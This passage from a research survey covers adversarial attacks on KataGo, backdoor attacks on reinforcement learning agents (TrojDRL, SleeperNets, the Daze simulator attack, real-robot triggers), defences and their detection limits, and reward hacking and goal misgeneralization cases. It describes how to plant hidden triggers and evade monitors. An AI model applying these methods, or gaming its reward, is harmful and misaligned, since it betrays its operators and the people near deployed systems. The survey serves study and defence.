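KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable probably all use convolutional networks, which process the board through small filters that each cover a few neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues replaced these with a vision transformer, in which each layer can directly relate any two parts of the board. They trained it from scratch through self-play for 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits, it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

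The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite never having played it before. After further training, an adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Training that adversary took 4.7 times as much compute in total as training the victim, mainly because the victim's training was so short. The additional training took about 410 GPU-days, or roughly three quarters of the compute used to train the victim. The experiment therefore shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, but gives little information about how much compute an attack would need against a transformer trained as long as KataGo.

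### Measuring robustness by the attacker's costs

For the Atari agents and the walkers, researchers could fix a perturbation budget ε and measure what an attacker could do within it. An opponent in Go makes only legal moves, so there is no perturbation to limit. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much computing an attacker needs instead. For a policy π with a fixed amount of search per move, they define its robustness at level p as

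$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\,C(\pi_{\text{adv}}) : \Pr(\pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p\,\}$$

where C is the compute needed to train an adversary that uses no more computing per move than π. With p = 0.5, this is the cost of the cheapest adversary that wins at least half of its games. Dividing by the cost of training π gives a relative measure. At level 0.5 it can't be more than 100%, because an attacker could always repeat the victim's whole training and win half of the games with the resulting copy.

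Experiments can only set an upper limit on this number, since someone may later find an attack that needs less training. The measure also applies only if the attacker doesn't have the victim's weights, because anyone who has them can copy the program and win half of the games without any training.

Training the atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the 28,296 used to train the defended program. But about 21,700 of those 28,296 went into KataGo's ordinary training, and the nine defensive rounds added roughly 6,600. The attack therefore used about a fifth as much compute as the defence, so the 5% figure overstates the attacker's advantage.

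Attackers can also build on each other's work. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days to train in total, but it started from the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against the May 2023 network. The additional training took only about 290 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. An attacker who already has an earlier adversary may therefore need very little extra compute to beat a new defence.

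The defences still made KataGo harder to attack. The original adversary won 72% of its games against an undefended KataGo at 10 million visits, whereas the atari adversary won almost none against a defended one at 4,096 visits. An attacker without an earlier adversary to start from would also need more computing power than before. A defended KataGo that can search for longer is much harder to beat, but none of the defences stopped it from making mistakes that an amateur would avoid. Tseng and colleagues treat avoiding such mistakes as a separate standard, which they call human robustness.

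### Why the network misjudges rings

Wu suggested that the convolutional design causes the mistake. Information crosses such a network in small steps, so the network may learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and that rule may fail for very large groups. For example, a rule that adds up liberties along a chain of stones might count some liberties twice when the chain closes into a ring.

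Wang and colleagues found evidence of a fairly specific fault in KataGo. They compared its internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training on attack positions changed the activity in those same channels.

Network design does seem to affect how serious the weakness is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (IJCAI 2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers. This reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24% on 24 recorded games of the original cyclic adversary. However, they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old attacks.

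A second explanation is that self-play lacks variety. KataGo trains against itself, so if it never tries to capture a ring, it never has to defend one. Training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft II, might fill such gaps. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their 19 × 19 Go networks on a million human games, and the purely convolutional one was still highly vulnerable, so self-play can't be the only cause. People probably build few such rings in ordinary games too, so the common factor may be a lack of examples.

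Training on more examples was not enough alone. The nine rounds of training included many rings, but the next variation still beat KataGo. The variations differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it, and these differences barely matter to a person who has understood the idea. KataGo seems to learn each variation more or less separately. This explanation best fits the defence results, though it doesn't account for why the network generalizes so badly here when it does so well elsewhere in Go.

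There is also some disagreement about how many weaknesses the attacks reveal. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, suggested that the gift and atari attacks might work by delaying the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network and the search to detect. KataGo's developer replied that the atari attack and the attack on the transformer are both still cyclic. That leaves the gift attack as the clearest evidence of a separate weakness.

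If generalization is the problem, a defender could try to cover the remaining variations by brute force. Tseng and colleagues found that, over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Faster ways of finding varied attacks would therefore help most. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched for many weaknesses at once in a trained football team by keeping the most damaging starting position found for each part of the pitch. Nobody has shown that a similar search would find enough different attacks in Go.

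### A human victory without the trick

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a best-of-three match against KataGo, as PC Gamer reported in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. He used strong ordinary play rather than a cyclic attack. He had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. He lost the first game badly, then avoided complicated fights in the second and protected his lead.

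The match is evidence about KataGo's general strength under a handicap, not its resistance to adversarial policies. KataGo has continued training since the 2024 experiments and now also supports transformer networks. No one appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against its 2026 networks, so it is unclear whether the cyclic attack still works on them.

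## Backdoors planted during training

An attacker who can interfere with training can create a weakness instead of looking for an unintended one, such as KataGo's cyclic weakness. They do this by implanting a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger appears. For a self-driving car, the trigger might be a sticker on a stop sign and the behaviour might be to accelerate. Once training is over, the attacker only has to put up the sticker, whereas an attack on an already trained Atari agent requires access to the images the agent receives.

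The attacker has two aims. The agent should take a chosen target action whenever the trigger appears, whatever the consequences. Without the trigger, it should perform as well as a normally trained agent, so that its owner has no reason to be suspicious. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, express the aims as

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi^{+}(a^{+} \mid \delta(s))\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,|V_{\pi^{+}}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)|\,\big]$$

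Here π⁺ is the policy with the backdoor, π is a normally trained policy, a⁺ is the target action, and δ(s) is the state s with the trigger added. The left-hand expression is the probability of the target action when the trigger is present, and the right-hand expression is the difference in value between the two policies when the trigger is absent.

### A fixed reward for obeying the trigger

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2020) demonstrated the attack on agents that play Atari games. The trigger was a small square in the corner of the screen. During training, the attacker added it to a few screens and replaced the reward for the agent's next action with +1 if it was the target action and −1 otherwise. Atari agents usually train on rewards between −1 and 1, so the false rewards don't stand out.

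The penalty for other actions matters as much as the reward for the target action. The agents were trained with an actor-critic method, which makes an action more likely when its outcome is better than the critic predicted. If every action earned +1 when the trigger was present, the critic would learn to predict a high return there, and no action would seem better than another. With the penalty, an agent that takes the target action half the time earns 0 on average, so the target action earns 1 point more than predicted and the others earn 1 point less.

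Kiourti and colleagues tested the attack on six games. Altering as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to implant a target action. The agents played about as well as normal ones until the trigger square appeared, then did badly. The square did not affect normally trained agents this way, so the weakness came from the tampering rather than a general sensitivity to odd pixels.

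In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker changed the screens, the rewards and some of the agent's actions during training, as a company hired to train the agent could. In a weaker version, the attacker changed only the screens and rewards, as a supplier of the training environment could.

### Two small tasks that defeat a fixed reward

Rathbun and colleagues used two very small MDPs to prove that a fixed reward can fail at either aim. In one, the agent begins in the Start state, where the target action ends the episode. The other action leads to the Survive state, where the agent earns a reward at every step from then on.

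Suppose that the attacker pays +1 or −1, each step of survival earns 1, and γ = 0.9. If the trigger appears in Start, the agent's options are worth:

- **Target action:** 1, and nothing afterwards.
- **Other action:** −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which comes to −1 + 9 = 8.

The agent therefore learns to ignore the trigger, and longer training won't change that. With these rewards, the attack fails whenever γ is above two thirds. (The paper gives a threshold of one half because its proof does not discount the first survival reward.)

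If the attacker increased the injected reward to ±10, the target action would be worth 10 and the other action about −1. But the attacker would have to know how large the task's own rewards are, and a larger injected reward can distort the agent's normal behaviour.

The other MDP demonstrates this distortion. Two routes lead to a goal, and the slow one passes through one more state than the fast one. The reward for reaching the goal equals the attacker's reward for the target action. With γ = 0.99, the extra step reduces the goal's value by about 1%, but it also gives the trigger one more chance to appear and the agent one more chance to collect the attacker's reward. If the trigger appears in more than 1% of states during training, the slow route is worth more. The agent then takes the slow route even when there is no trigger, and its owner sees it take longer than necessary.

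Both problems appeared when Rathbun and colleagues used the weaker version of TrojDRL on a simulated racing car. With an attacker's reward of 5, the car took the target action only 18% of the time when the trigger was present, but it kept 96% of its normal return. Doubling the reward raised the success rate to 73%, but the car kept only 27% of its normal return. The results varied widely between training runs, but neither reward achieved both aims.

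### A payment that adjusts to the next state

Rathbun and colleagues designed SleeperNets, an attack that changes the reward according to the state that follows. When the trigger is present, the attacker adds a bonus for the target action and subtracts the discounted value of the next state. Learning algorithms estimate an action's value as its reward plus that same discounted value, so the two cancel and only the bonus is left.

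In the survival example, the next state is worth 9 after discounting. The other action now has a reward of 0 minus 9, and the next state adds the 9 back, so its total value is 0. The target action is still worth 1, so the agent takes it no matter how valuable survival is. The attacker also adjusts the reward for the step before the trigger so that meeting a trigger doesn't change the value of the states that lead to it, which removes the bonus for taking the slow route.

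Rathbun and colleagues proved two theorems about the altered task:

1. A policy is optimal in the states with the trigger if and only if it always takes the target action there.
2. A policy is optimal in the normal states if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

An algorithm that finds the best policy for the altered task therefore achieves both of the attacker's aims. The proofs assume that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the original state can be recovered from the altered one. They also use the exact value of each state, which an attacker wouldn't know. SleeperNets instead waits until an episode ends, estimates each state's value from the rewards that followed it, and alters the episode's record before the network learns from it, so the attacker must have broken into the machine that runs the training.

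The table compares SleeperNets with the weaker version of TrojDRL on agents trained with PPO. Success is the probability that the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. Normal return is a percentage of an untampered agent's return, capped at 100%. The budget is the largest share of observations the attacker could alter.

| Environment | Budget | SleeperNets: success | SleeperNets: normal return | TrojDRL: success | TrojDRL: normal return |
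|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Atari) | 0.03% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Q\*bert (Atari) | 0.03% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Car racing | 0.5% | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Merging on a highway | 0.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% |
| Robot car avoiding obstacles | 0.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |

The attacker often poisoned less data than the budget allowed, because it stopped altering data whenever its success rate reached 100%. The poisoning rate fell to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% (six observations in a million) in Bitcoin trading.

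A third attack, BadRL, concentrates on the states where the target action would do the most harm. Such states are rare on the highway, so BadRL altered very little data and succeeded only 0.2% of the time.

The fixed reward did nearly as well as SleeperNets in the two Atari games and in trading, so many tasks don't pose the risk to the attacker shown in the two small MDPs. A further test supports this. Rathbun and colleagues switched off the part of SleeperNets that subtracts the value of the next state, and with the larger of two rewards, the attack still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time in four of the six environments, but success fell to 22% in car racing.

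Some of the triggers were also artificial. In the trading task, the trigger was an extra input that was 1 when the attacker wanted the target action and 0 otherwise. This is a fair test of whether the agent can learn a backdoor, but a real trading system would have no such input.

### A backdoor in the simulator

Breaking into a training machine is difficult, and a careful owner might notice altered rewards. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, describe an attack called Daze that requires neither a break-in nor access to the rewards. The attacker writes a simulator and waits for other people to train their agents in it. Many simulators only receive actions and return the resulting states, while the user's own program calculates the rewards, so the simulator's maker can't see or change them.

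Daze relies on random actions being a bad strategy in almost any task worth training for. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to what the agent observes. If the agent does not respond with the target action, the simulator ignores the agent's choices for a while and carries out random actions instead. If the agent does respond with the target action, the simulator removes the trigger without carrying out the action and lets the agent choose again from the same situation.

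Suppose a robot is approaching an intersection, where sensible driving would earn it 50 more points and a few random movements would reduce that to 35. If the agent commands the robot to accelerate when the trigger appears, the simulator doesn't carry out the command, and the robot still earns the 50 points. Any other command leads to the random movements and the lower score. The agent therefore learns to accelerate whenever the trigger appears, and on a real robot the motors carry out that command.

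Rathbun and colleagues proved that any optimal policy in the altered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and is also optimal for the normal task. The proof assumes that random actions are never part of an optimal policy. They argue that this assumption rarely matters in practice, because an agent that can safely act at random now will usually reach a point where it can't.

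They compared Daze with versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets they had adapted to continuous controls. All results in the table come from simulation, with the trigger in 1% of training states. An action counts as a success if every control is within 0.2 of its target, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Task | Daze: success | TrojDRL: success | SleeperNets: success | Return with Daze | Normal agent's return |
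|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (a simple arm) | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Carrying a ball on a plate | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

SleeperNets did much worse here than in 2024, when every task had a short list of possible actions. The way it was adapted for continuous controls may partly explain the drop, since the researchers suggest that altering rewards may need a new approach for such controls. In four Atari games, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time and Daze 97.6% to 99.9%.

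Daze also alters more of the training than the 1% figure includes, because its periods of random movement took up another 0.2% to 2.3% of the steps in the tasks in the table.

### Triggers on real robots

The last two tasks in the table were simulated versions of tasks for real wheeled robots with depth cameras. In one, a TurtleBot2 had to wait for another robot to cross an intersection before crossing it. In the other, a Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling.

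Both robots did their tasks without the foam, but with it the TurtleBot2 drove into the other robot, and the Fetch turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Rathbun and colleagues say this is, to the best of their knowledge, the first case of a reinforcement learning backdoor causing harmful behaviour on real robots. Their evidence is videos and speeds recorded with and without the trigger. It shows that the backdoor can carry over to hardware, but they give no success rate for the real robots.

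In *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the success of backdoor attacks on a physical robot. They write that earlier work had studied such backdoors "almost exclusively in simulation". Their robot, a TurtleBot3, steered around obstacles using a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor.

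A patch can change the camera image but not the lidar readings. The policy combines the two, so a patch that works in one position may fail in another, where the lidar measures different distances. The patch also looks different depending on lighting and viewing angle. The robot's ordinary control software makes the attack harder too, because it limits speed, smooths commands and tries to avoid collisions.

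Huang and colleagues therefore trained the policy on many versions of the patch. They produced these with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and then varied their size, angle, colour and brightness. The policy learned to respond to a family of patches, so the attacker needed to print only one of them.

The table shows how often the real robot reached its goal without the patch and how often it performed the target behaviour with the patch. The researchers trained the robot with PPO and, separately, with TRPO.

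| Attack | PPO: reached goal | PPO: target behaviour | TRPO: reached goal | TRPO: target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Varied patches | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

When Huang and colleagues replaced the varied patches with a single fixed one and kept the rest of their method, success with PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. Varying the patches helps, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the lidar, because they did not test a robot with only a camera.

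The attack altered 5% of the training steps, ten times the largest budget in the SleeperNets table. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only insert altered samples, but their method also adds a term to the training objective, which requires control of the training program.

### Cleaning the observations

One defence is to remove the trigger before the policy receives the observation. In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed a method that needs no retraining and no knowledge of the trigger. The defender records observations from a clean environment and works out the directions in which they vary. The defender then projects each new observation onto those directions, which removes everything else. For example, if a corner of the screen is black in every clean recording, the projection removes a white square placed there as a trigger.

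Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested this method on Breakout, in which the player knocks tiles out of a wall. When the trigger was a white square in the corner, the method removed it and restored the agent's score. They then used a trigger that looked like part of the game, a missing tile where the rules would not produce one. Because tiles also disappear in normal play, the projection left the gap in place and the trigger still worked.

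Keeping more or fewer directions made little difference. The method also took several days to run, longer than it took to train the agent. Its guarantee depends on the trigger lying outside the normal variation of the observations, and the attacker chooses the trigger.

### Signs inside the network and in its actions

Even if a trigger looks natural, the network has to react to it. Vyas and colleagues looked for this reaction in the network's activations, the outputs of its individual units. They trained an agent to navigate a small grid containing lava, with a backdoor that made it walk into the lava when certain lava squares formed a cross.

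The detector records the activations of 64 units during 10,000 clean episodes and notes each unit's normal range. It then counts the activations outside these ranges in a new episode and raises an alarm if there are too many. The best version ignored the most extreme 2% of clean values at each end. It caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without one.

These figures are less reassuring when triggers are rare. If one episode in a thousand contained a trigger, there would be about 33 false alarms for every real one. The researchers suggest handing control to a person after an alarm, which would be hard to sustain at that rate. They also tested only one small environment and picked the best of nine detectors, each with 80 possible alarm levels. Results might be worse on a new task. They did not test an attacker who trains the network to keep its activations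 within normal ranges.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, look at the probabilities the policy gives to its actions instead. Their method calculates a drift score at each step:

$$\mathrm{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Here p is the probability of action k at step t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.05. If p rises to 0.45, the action adds 8 to the score, whereas a rise to 0.30 adds only 0.5.

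Yu and colleagues found that a backdoor changes the distribution of an agent's scores even when no trigger is present, because the policy has to serve two purposes. Compared with those of clean agents, the scores of agents with backdoors were more spread out in Breakout but less spread out in simulated sumo wrestling, so the defender has to know what is normal for each task.

If the score stays high for several steps, the method can replace the policy's action with the most common action at that time step in clean runs. This requires no retraining, and Yu and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier defences with both single and multiple agents. But the replacement depends on the time step, not the robot's situation, so in an environment that changes from run to run, the usual action at step 200 could be wrong. The detector could also miss a target action that is common in normal use.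 For example, if a robot accelerates most of the time, the detector may not flag it for accelerating into an intersection.

### Searching for the trigger and removing the backdoor

A defender can also try to find the trigger and then train the policy to ignore it, which is roughly how three earlier methods, PolicyCleanse, BIRD and SHINE, work. According to Yu and colleagues, all three rely on unusual rewards to detect the backdoor and on retraining that takes a lot of computation to remove it. They can therefore miss a backdoor that leaves the rewards looking normal. BIRD and the cleaning method of Bharti and colleagues are meant to work against any backdoor, but a 2025 paper by Rathbun, Oprea and Amato reported that attackers can evade them by choosing suitable triggers.

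Backdoors are harder to find when the trigger is a sequence of events, such as a series of moves by the opponent in a competitive game. Vyas and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that lowered the victim's win rate from 37% to 17%. The attack resembles an adversarial policy, except that the attacker has planted the weakness in advance.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for trigger sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, the method KataGo uses to explore possible moves. It only needs to run the policy, without reading its weights or retraining it. In tests on software that manages mobile phone networks, it raised the detection rate for hidden triggers by more than 61.4 percentage points. In a contest between simulated humanoids, planning around the triggers raised the victim's win rate from 35% to 53%.

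### Vetting simulators and training machines

It is safer to stop an attacker from planting the backdoor in the first place. To defend against SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues recommend training on isolated machines that are hard for an attacker to reach and actively checking for attacks. The owner could look for very large rewards, since the attack may have to use them to cancel the value of the next state. The owner could also recalculate each reward from the recorded state and action, but this check would have to run somewhere the attacker can't reach.

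None of this would reveal Daze, because the rewards are correct for what happened in the simulator. Defences that learn from clean data also have a problem, because that data would normally come from the tampered simulator. Recordings from the real robot would avoid this, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

Rathbun and colleagues therefore advise using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code people can inspect. They warn that inspection can miss an attack, because simulators already add noise to observations and actions for domain randomization. A malicious developer could hide the trigger and the random movements in this noise, especially when thousands of simulations run in parallel.

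In principle, a user could replay the agent's commands in a second simulator and look for movements that don't match. Ordinary disturbances would also cause mismatches, so the user would have to check whether the unexplained movements tend to follow a particular pattern in the observations. Rathbun and colleagues leave developing such a test to future work and did not measure how often a code review would find the backdoor.

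## Agents that pursue the wrong objective without any attacker

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

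Training had found a policy with a high return, as it was designed to. Nobody had tampered with the reward the way an attacker does to plant a backdoor.

### Why circling beats finishing

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the lagoon is attractive. Suppose that each target is worth 1 point and that the boat hits one every five steps, whether it races or circles. The race takes 200 steps and then the episode ends, while circling can go on indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

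$$\text{racing: } \frac{1-0.99^{200}}{1-0.99^{5}} \approx 17.7 \qquad\qquad \text{circling: } \frac{1}{1-0.99^{5}} \approx 20.4$$

Circling scores higher because the targets in the lagoon never run out, even though they come no faster there. A boat that crosses the finish line gives up the targets it could still have hit, which are worth another 20.4 points at that moment. A bonus for finishing would therefore change the result only if it exceeded 20.4 points, the value of about 20 targets.

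Training can produce the loop gradually. An untrained boat steers almost at random and hits a few targets, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to each hit more likely. In the lagoon, a boat that keeps turning after one hit soon meets another target, which makes turning even more likely. The value function then rates the lagoon highly, so leaving it appears worse than staying. Fires and crashes affect training only if they make the boat miss targets.

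DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping helps an agent that would otherwise have to reach the finish by luck before it learned anything, but it can also change which policy is best. One form avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the distance covered along the course, and adds

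$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward whenever the boat moves from s to s′. If γ is close to 1, a boat that advances from 10 metres to 20 gains about 10 points, and loses them again when it turns back. Circling therefore earns nothing. The method still needs a proper reward for finishing, and a measure of progress that the designer trusts.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

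The boat race is an example of reward misspecification, because the reward was wrong. When an agent exploits such a reward, researchers call it reward hacking. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the agent learns to pursue something else that happened to coincide with it during training. The two failures differ in the return the agent earns on its training reward. The boat's return was high, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal earns a low return once conditions change.

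*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated the second failure with CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The researchers used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

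The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same points on every level, so no update could favour one over the other. The agents learned the one that was easier for the network.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, which makes the failure harder to measure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for an untrained program that only moved or jumped right. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind the agent.

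The agents might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. However, the agent's critic assigned its highest values to positions beside the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals, so a designer who inspected only the value estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

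An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to its intended goal. In another of the researchers' games, an agent collects keys and earns points by using them to open chests. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

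Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure can be more dangerous than incompetence. An agent that stops working in new conditions may cause an accident, but one that skillfully pursues the wrong objective can reach harmful states that an incompetent agent never would.

### More capable agents and lower intended rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether better agents make fewer of these mistakes when the reward is misspecified. They defined an intended reward for each of four simulated tasks, then built nine flawed versions in all that a designer might plausibly have used instead. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the intended ones, varying the number of weights in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

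| Task | Flaw in the stated reward | Did the intended reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic rules | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
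| Pandemic rules | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalizes jerky movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the clearest traffic case, an agent controlled a few cars that had to join a busy highway from a ramp. The researchers wanted short commutes, but they rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which briefly slowed the other traffic. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

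A hypothetical example shows how stopping on the ramp can increase the stated reward, the average speed of all cars. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If merging slows traffic so that all 21 cars travel at 22 metres a second, the average is 22. If the car on the ramp stops and the others continue at 25, the average is 20 × 25 ÷ 21, or about 23.8. The reward is higher in the second case, even though the car on the ramp never reaches its destination.

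The switch from merging to blocking was abrupt. Pan and colleagues call such jumps phase transitions, and they occurred in four of the five harmful cases. There is probably no useful halfway point between the two strategies, so an agent's behaviour changes all at once when blocking becomes the best option it can find. Extrapolating from tests on a series of small networks would have given little warning.

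The change was gradual in the insulin case. The agent read a simulated diabetic patient's glucose level every five minutes and chose a dose. Its stated reward was a low risk of dangerous glucose levels, while the intended reward was a low total cost for a patient who struggles to pay. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. At the researchers' prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 units or so. It prevented fewer than that, so the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. Many patients and doctors would still prefer that treatment, so whether the agent failed depends on whose objective counts as the intended one.

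Other kinds of capability besides size also mattered. In the traffic task, agents that could set their acceleration more precisely earned about the same stated reward but a lower intended one. In Riverraid, where the agent flies a plane over a river, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the intended reward and then lowered it. A few Riverraid agents also found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

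The flawed rewards were plausible. In most cases, the stated and intended rewards rose and fell together, even in the behaviour of the fully trained agents, so checking that a reward usually agrees with the real aim is not enough. Pan and colleagues chose the nine flaws themselves, so the five-in-nine rate does not estimate how often ordinary rewards fail this way. The result still shows that greater capability can make a flawed reward more harmful.

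### What the anomaly detectors caught

If the intended reward is hard to measure, a designer might look for strange behaviour instead. Pan and colleagues gathered 74 policies from the traffic and pandemic tasks, and one of the researchers labelled 38 of these policies problematic. For each task, they also supplied a trusted policy, a fairly small network with acceptable results. A detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. Its score is either the average or the range of the differences.

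Each percentage below is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen problematic policy than to an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. The Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger formulas both measure how much two sets of probabilities differ.

| Task and flaw | Average (Jensen–Shannon) | Average (Hellinger) | Range (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
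| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck traffic, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic rules, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The two detectors based on averages did little better than guessing on the blocked ramp, a flaw that a person would spot at a glance. The detector based on the range did better there but worse on a closely related flaw, and a designer wouldn't know beforehand which one to use. The samples were also small. The pandemic set had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, so a score of 88.1% means the detector ranked 37 of 42 pairs correctly.

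This kind of detector also measures only difference, so a policy that managed the traffic much better would look as suspicious as one that blocked the ramp. Adding the detector's score to the training objective might discourage bad behaviour, but Pan and colleagues warn that the agent would then learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

### Learning the reward from people

Designers struggle to write down what they want, so they can have people judge the agent's behaviour instead. The agent then trains on a reward model, like the one in RAT, learned from people's comparisons of short clips. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, because anyone watching can see that it isn't racing.

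People who judge an agent from clips, however, can only reward what they see. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the person watching. A reward model trained on such judgments can also be wrong about behaviour unlike anything in the clips, and an agent that maximizes the predicted reward tends to find those errors. In an experiment that Pan and colleagues cite, an agent trained on a learned reward for Pong kept hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

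Ordinary feedback wouldn't have helped in CoinRun, because clips of an agent running right and fetching the coin look the same if the coin is always on the right. People have to see a situation in which the two goals differ. Armstrong and colleagues had a program compare images from 50 new levels with the training levels and propose two possible rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right. A person then chose between two pictures, one typical of each reward. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%.

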